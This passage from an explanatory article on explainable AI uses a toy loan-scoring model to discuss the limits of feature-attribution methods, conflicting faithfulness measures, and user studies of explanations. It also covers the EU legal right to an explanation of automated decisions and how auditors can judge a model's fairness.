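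The bank can also retrain the model with a different random seed. When features are correlated, the new model may make equally good predictions from different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that no ranking of features can then be all three of faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to the score.

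The example with region shows how the proof works. One training run produces a formula that uses income and ignores region, and another produces a formula that uses region and ignores income. A faithful ranking must put income first for one formula and region first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking therefore has to give up one of the three properties. For example, averaging over many retrained models could produce a stable tie between income and region, but a tie wouldn't be true of either formula.

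When a ranking changes after retraining, the old and new rankings may therefore each describe their own model accurately. The change is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers, but not for a bank that has to explain the one model it uses. Stability doesn't show that an explanation is true either, since guided backpropagation kept giving the same maps as Adebayo and colleagues randomised more of the network.

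### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

An attribution can pass all these tests and still be useless for a particular question, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the score, or whether the model responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Under the theorem's conditions, an answer based on the attribution is not guaranteed to be better than a coin toss.

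The conditions are:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the whole model.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
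- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the question is about with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks of the common ReLU type, which are themselves made of linear pieces, meet this condition.
- The user knows nothing else about the model.

For example, suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, an applicant earns 30,000, and the baseline is someone who earns 60,000. Two models both give the applicant 50 points and the baseline 60. In the first, the score rises by a point for every extra thousand between 25,000 and 35,000. In the second, it falls by a point for every extra thousand in that range and climbs again above it. Any complete method gives income −10 in both models, but a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

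Conversely, if the lender changed only the baseline's score, from 60 to 45, the attribution would change from −10 to +5, even though the model would still treat incomes near 30,000 exactly as before.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues can choose a model that uses only the feature in question. Every other feature then gets an attribution of zero, so completeness determines that feature's attribution.

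They state the result in terms of a test that looks at an attribution and decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the test accepts it. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the test rejects the first. The theorem says

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

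A coin toss scores 0.5 on each and already reaches this limit.

This is a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a family of very simple polynomial models, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each.

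In the experiments, the researchers varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded what the network did, and tried to predict the result from the attribution. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds because the features were single pixels, and people rarely use a heat map to ask about one pixel.

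The theorem does not rule out several uses of these methods. If the model is linear, any of them describes it correctly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the model responds, because it depends only on the model's behavior near the input. SHAP can still divide a score among the features according to its rules, since the theorem only concerns what someone can infer from the result. The theorem as stated does not cover the loan model's yes-or-no features, but the two lenders whose marked applications looked identical showed the same problem.

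The theorem doesn't apply to running the model, because running it doesn't combine its behaviour near the applicant and at the baseline into one number. At an income of 31,000, one of the two models above gives 51 points and the other gives 49, so a single query answers the question.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature. If *L* is the most that the output can change per unit of the feature, *δ* is the size of the range, *ε* is the smallest effect that matters and *n* is the number of random queries, then

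sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε* / (*Lδ*))ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because the test is positive only when a query has shown an effect. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. But if ten features can change together, as with the pixels of a watermark, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct queries work best when the user has a specific question about a few features.

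### When explanations disagree

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues described the results of heat-map methods as surprisingly divergent. If two results are meant to be the same quantity but differ, at least one is wrong. This would be the case if two programs estimated Shapley values for the same score, replaced missing features in the same way, and gave our applicant's loan length values of −7.5 and −12. The cause could be a small sample or a fault in the code, and running both programs on a model with known Shapley values should reveal which.

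Disagreement between different quantities, such as SHAP values and the coefficients of a linear fit, doesn't need such a repair. Methods can also describe different neighbourhoods of the same input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Han and others that for methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution doesn't match the model. Turning each explanation into a prediction about a run of the model helps show whether two explanations conflict. For example, anyone can check the prediction "a short loan would add 30 points" by running the model with a short loan.

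The measures researchers use to settle these disagreements also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares several, including two common measures based on deletion. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in output when the marked features are removed, which should be large. *Sufficiency* is the change when only the marked features remain, which should be small.

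These two criteria disagree about our applicant. Suppose one explanation marks only income and another marks only loan length, and the bank removes entries by averaging over their possible values:

| Marked entry | Score without it | Change (higher is better) | Score with only this entry | Change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Loan length | 50 | 15 | 60 | 25 |

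Loan length is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and income is better by sufficiency. Both results are correct. Loan length matters only in combination with employment, so which explanation is better depends on whether the test starts with a full form or an empty one.

Another measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to be complete pass this test by construction. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore means little without the name of the measure, and users should choose a measure that resembles their intended use. For example, someone who wants to shorten an application form should choose sufficiency, because the model will have to work with the entries that remain.

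### Can a local method be unfaithful?

Søgaard's claim that local methods can't be unfaithful depends on his definition of faithfulness as a fit without error. Local methods don't fit anything, so they have no such error to measure.

The conclusion follows from that definition, but the randomisation results show that a method can meet the definition without describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation computes exactly what its formula prescribes, so Søgaard would have to call it faithful. Yet in the original tests, it produced the same maps for a trained Inception network and for one with random weights.

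The deletion results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking at finding the pixels that retrained networks needed, but Søgaard could reply that those were not the networks the maps described. He could also attribute both failures to misinterpretation, arguing that the numbers were accurate but people were wrong to treat them as a guide to what mattered.

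A bank that prints −7.5 beside "long loan" is making a claim about the model, and that claim can be false even if the arithmetic is right, so that reply separates the number from the explanation too sharply. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore applies to local attributions, since it requires them to predict the effects of interventions. The paper argues that gradients fail this test when the change is larger than the small neighbourhood they describe.

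Local methods can also compute their own quantities inaccurately. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, integrated gradients should give 1 at *x* = 2. A program that takes only three points along the path, at one third, two thirds and the end, finds gradients of 1, 0 and 0 and reports 0.67. The completeness check is useful here because it reveals the missing third, and using more points would fix the error.

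Søgaard is right about the plain gradient in the narrow sense that it correctly gives the rate of change at one point. The gradient becomes unfaithful when someone uses it to answer a different question, such as which parts of the input the model relied on.

### Checks for each type of output

Statistics, including proportions, need an estimate of sampling error as well as a test against the model. For example, Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs, which gives a 95% interval of about 92% to 99%. The table lists the main checks for each form of explanation.

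| Output | Check against the model | Check for stability or sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map or attribution | Randomise the weights, recode the input, delete the marked parts | Repeat with new random numbers and another reasonable baseline |
| Removal score | Look for redundant parts by removing them together | Repeat with new altered copies and another replacement value |
| Counterfactual | Run the model on the altered input, then undo the changes one at a time | Repeat the search from other starting points, and test the result on a retrained model |
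| Anchor or other rule | Look for realistic cases that fit the rule but get another decision | Give an interval for precision and report coverage |
| Surrogate model | Compare its predictions with the model's on cases not used to fit it | Refit it on a new sample |
| Written reason | Change the feature it names and run the model again | Ask for the reason several times |
| Importance statistic | Compare ordinary and conditional shuffling when features are correlated | Repeat the shuffle, and give an interval based on the number of cases |
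| Effect curve | Plot individual curves, and mark regions with little data | Draw an interval around the curve |
| Average or cluster of local explanations | Test the local method first, then edit the suspected clue | Repeat with a new sample of inputs |
| Probe or concept score | Compare with control labels or random concepts, then change the activations | Retrain with new examples and report the spread |
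| Attribution graph | Suppress the sparse features in the original model | Repeat over many prompts, and give an interval for the share that agree |

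## Giving the explanation to the person who needs it

An explanation can pass every check in that table and still mislead its reader. Our applicant's SHAP values are correct, but a refusal letter that listed them would put low income first. The applicant might spend years trying to earn more, apply again for the same long loan, and be refused again at 55 points. The same list would be harmless to a developer looking for a fault or an auditor judging the whole system, but it wouldn't answer their questions either.

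### Testing explanations on people

The only way to find out whether an explanation helps is to give it to people and set them a task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used text and tables to test whether explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They compared LIME, anchors, a method based on the decision boundary, a method based on prototypes (typical cases), and a combination of these. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's behaviour on tables, and prototypes helped them predict how a model would respond to an altered input.

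This is less favourable to anchors than their inventors' own test, but the students in that test could skip any case they were unsure about.

A prediction test would reveal the fault in the linear fit around our applicant. Someone who trusted the fit would expect the bank to approve an employed, low-income applicant who wants a short loan, but someone who had read the two loan rules would correctly predict a refusal.

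Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way for a bank to choose between two versions of a letter, and it is better to score people's answers as well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a large study that did both. Participants read a short text and a question, saw a virtual agent's explanation, rated their understanding and agreement, and chose one of four answers. They then saw the correct answer and their running total. At the end, they filled in surveys about trust.

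An explanation might help people do more than predict the model's behaviour. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) used randomised experiments to test four common types of explanation against three aims. An explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and lead them to trust it to the right degree. The tasks were predicting whether defendants would reoffend and predicting forest cover.

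The second aim is a problem for every explanation of the loan model so far. Attributions and counterfactuals describe how the model reaches a score of 35, but not how often people with that score fail to repay. The bank could add repayment rates for past borrowers with similar scores, but if it has always refused people who score 35, it has no such records.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* tested something close to the third aim. Participants saw a photograph with an AI system's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. In one example, the system had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, so the correct answer was no. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs. An earlier version of the study, *Nearest-neighbor is more useful than feature attribution in improving human accuracy*, reports 320 lay participants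 and 11 experts.

Overall, heat maps were no more effective than the similar photographs. On a harder task, telling dog breeds apart, people and the AI system together performed worse with heat maps. One likely reason is that a heat map can show that the system used a bird's head, but not whether the head belongs to a lorikeet. Similar photographs at least give people something to compare the bird with.

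### The developer looking for a fault

A developer often wants to know whether a model relies on a false clue, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. This is hardest to find out when nobody suspects the clue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added false clues to training data to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested three types of explanation on these models: feature attributions, concept scores and rankings of training examples.

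None of the three was effective when the user didn't know the clue in advance. They were especially poor at revealing clues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heat map can mark the background but can't show that the blur mattered, just as greying out patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". A concept score could test for blur, but somebody would first have to collect blurred pictures, which they would do only if they already suspected blur.

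Attributions also gave false alarms, suggesting that a model relied on a clue when it didn't. In the earlier loan example, SHAP with conditional draws gave our applicant's region −5 points although the formula doesn't include region. A developer could waste days looking for where the model uses region.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown false clues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task, using models that rely on a false clue and models that don't. If the explanations differ between two such models, they contain information about the clue. But a developer usually has one model and no clean copy to compare it with, and so could miss a real difference.

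The copyright tag is consistent with the 2022 results, because it was visible once somebody looked at the right heat maps. For less visible clues, a developer would do better to list the likely ones and test each directly, for instance by blurring the backgrounds and rerunning the model.

Developers also need statistics, and they may use whichever one their software computes by default. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, report that many common tools rank features by mean absolute attribution over the training data. They argue that this average isn't always appropriate, and they interviewed developers to find out whether comparing several rankings would help. For the loan model, SHAP ranks income first and shuffling ranks it last, so a developer who saw both rankings would have a reason to look for an interaction.

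A useful note to the developer of the loan model would describe the interaction and include a pair of cases that shows it:

> Changing loan length moves every score by 30 points and reverses every decision, while changing income moves every score by 20 points and reverses none. Employed applicants score higher with a long loan, and self-employed applicants score higher with a short one. For example, a low-income, self-employed applicant scores 35 with a long loan and 65 with a short one. Could you check this pattern against the repayment records?

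The last sentence matters because only the repayment records can show whether the 15-point term is a fault.

### The person subject to the decision

Our applicant doesn't need to know how loan length affects everybody. A letter based on the SHAP values would be about the right person, but it would answer the wrong question:

> Compared with our average applicant, you lost 10 points for your income, 7.5 for the length of the loan and 7.5 for being self-employed.

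A letter based on counterfactuals is more useful:

> We refused your application because you are self-employed and asked for a long loan. Your score was 35, and we approve applications that score 60 or more. We also took your income into account. If you had asked for a short loan, you would have scored 65, and we would have approved the application. We would also have approved it if you had been employed and asked for a long loan. If you had been employed and asked for a short loan, your score would still have been 35. A high income alone would have raised your score to 55, which is not enough.

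The bank could also return the application form with "long" and "self-employed" highlighted. The highlights correctly show which entries led to the decision, but without the letter's text, a reader could easily assume that both have to change.

The letter mentions income even though income didn't affect the decision. If the bank has recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the applicant should be able to find out and correct it. The warning about income also prevents the mistake that the first letter could lead to.

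### What an EU court requires

A real case much like our applicant's reached the EU's highest court. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the company had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

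Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and had sent her a score. That score indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was false.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data the company used. A merely plausible explanation is therefore not enough. If our bank's clerk blamed the refusal on low income, the letter might be clear and polite, but it would not describe how the bank reached its decision.

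The judgment also rules out sending someone only a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The loan formula, 50 + 20*a* + 15*te*, means nothing to an applicant who doesn't know how the bank coded the three features, though a bank might argue that a formula this short isn't complex. Even an applicant who knows the coding would have to work out that a job and a short loan cancel each other out.

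By contrast, the Court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Austrian court to decide whether it would be enough in this case. A bank shouldn't read this as permission to send a single counterfactual. An applicant who read only "We would have approved a short loan" wouldn't learn that the bank had used employment and income, even though the sentence is clear and true.

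The word "result" can also be read in two ways. The judgment gives a credit profile as an example of a result, so a changed score could count as a different result even if the decision stays the same. A high income would raise our applicant's score from 35 to 55 without changing the refusal. The longer letter above covers both readings because it gives the score and the decision for each change.

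A company that calls its formula a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's, deny access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Other national courts must follow the ruling when the same issue comes up, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

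### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, set out in *Article 86* of the European Commission's consolidated text. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about someone, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses.

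The GDPR ruling concerned decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 has no such condition, so it could also cover a loan officer who reads the score and then decides. The letter would have to describe the officer's part as well:

> Our scoring model gave your application 35 points, mainly because you are self-employed and asked for a long loan. A loan officer read the score and your application, and decided to follow the model's recommendation.

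A heat map or importance chart can't provide the second sentence, because the officer isn't part of the model. If the officer had refused the loan for another reason, even a perfect explanation of the score would misdescribe the decision.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence when both could apply. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the 2025 judgment should nevertheless guide how organisations interpret Article 86, since both laws aim to let people use the explanation to defend their rights.

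It is unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the same date for Article 86. But an amending law then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. According to the text of the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), the rules were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

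The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), duties that the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the Article 86 right until December 2027. An applicant refused by a fully automated system can already use the GDPR right.

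The content of the explanation is also unsettled. The Austrian ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) points out that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions on how to comply. BEUC wants official guidelines that would encourage organisations to explain decisions without being asked, and would require them to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to the authorities. A counterfactual alone would rarely contain enough. For example, our applicant's letter doesn't indicate whether the bank trained its model on biased data, and an individual applicant would struggle to find out.

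### The auditor judging the whole system

An auditor can investigate such questions, but needs more information than an applicant. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Vienna court appointed an expert to list what the company should disclose. The list included the customer's data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

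The Court of Justice asked for a simpler explanation for the customer, but the expert's list is a good start for an audit. For the loan model, the list would include the income at which "low" becomes "high", which the formula leaves out. An auditor would also need other people's scores, because unfairness between groups doesn't show in a single application.

The loan model also shows why an auditor should combine statistics with altered inputs:

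| Feature | Approval rate for each value | Change in score when only this feature changes | Decisions that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50% and 50% | 20 points | 0 of 8 |
| Loan length | 50% and 50% | 30 points | 8 of 8 |
| Employment | 50% and 50% | 30 points | 8 of 8 |

An auditor who only compared approval rates would conclude that the bank treats employed and self-employed people alike. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision with the other employment status. The auditor's report could put it this way:

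The bank approves half of its employed applicants and half of its self-employed ones. For long loans, it approves every employed applicant and no self-employed applicant. For short loans, it does the reverse. Income affects every applicant's score but doesn't change any of the decisions.

These rates hold only if all eight combinations are equally common. If four in five self-employed applicants wanted a long loan, the bank would approve only 20% of the self-employed. The auditor therefore needs to calculate the rates from the bank's real applicants and also test altered copies of their applications.

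In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied how the form of an explanation affects people's judgments of fairness. They trained a simple model on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. The model used age, race, the seriousness of the charge, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions. They trained a second version on data processed to reduce racial bias. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 67.1% and 67.6%, but the coefficient for African-American defendants fell from 0.177 to −0.036. In this type of model, these coefficients mean that being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 19% in the first version and lowered them by about 4% in the second.

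More than 160 people recruited online judged the fairness of the predictions with the help of four styles of explanation. Two were global and two were local. For our applicant, the four might read as follows:

| Style | Scope | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of each feature | Global | "A high income adds 20 points. Loan length and employment together add or subtract 15." |
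| Outcomes by group | Global | "We approve half of all self-employed applicants." |
| Sensitivity to changes | Local | "With a short loan, we would have approved your application." |
| Similar cases | Local | "We refused every past applicant whose entries matched yours." |

All four sentences are true, but the second makes the bank sound much fairer than the fourth does. Dodge and colleagues similarly found in an experiment that people considered some styles of explanation inherently less fair, while others increased their confidence that the algorithm was fair. People's earlier opinions about algorithms also influenced how they reacted.

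The study looked at two kinds of unfairness. One was a bias in the whole model, which processing the data reduced. The other affected individual defendants whose predictions would have changed if their race alone had been different. The original data contained only 23 such cases, all close to the decision boundary. Dodge and colleagues expected local explanations to be better at revealing problems with particular cases, and concluded that different styles of explanation may indeed be more effective for different kinds of unfairness.

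Race affected the predicted risk of every defendant in the original model, but for nearly all of them, changing race alone would not have changed the prediction. An auditor who read their counterfactual explanations one by one could conclude that race played no part, as someone could about income in the loan model. The coefficient reveals the bias at once, but the auditor also needs the counterfactuals to identify the 23 people whose prediction depended on race.

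The participants were not judges or professional auditors, and Dodge and colleagues deliberately showed them a high share of borderline cases. Experts looking at an ordinary sample might react differently. But if the style of an explanation can make the same model seem more or less fair, the organisation under audit has an incentive to pick the style that makes its model look fairest. The auditor should therefore decide which statistics and altered cases the bank has to produce.
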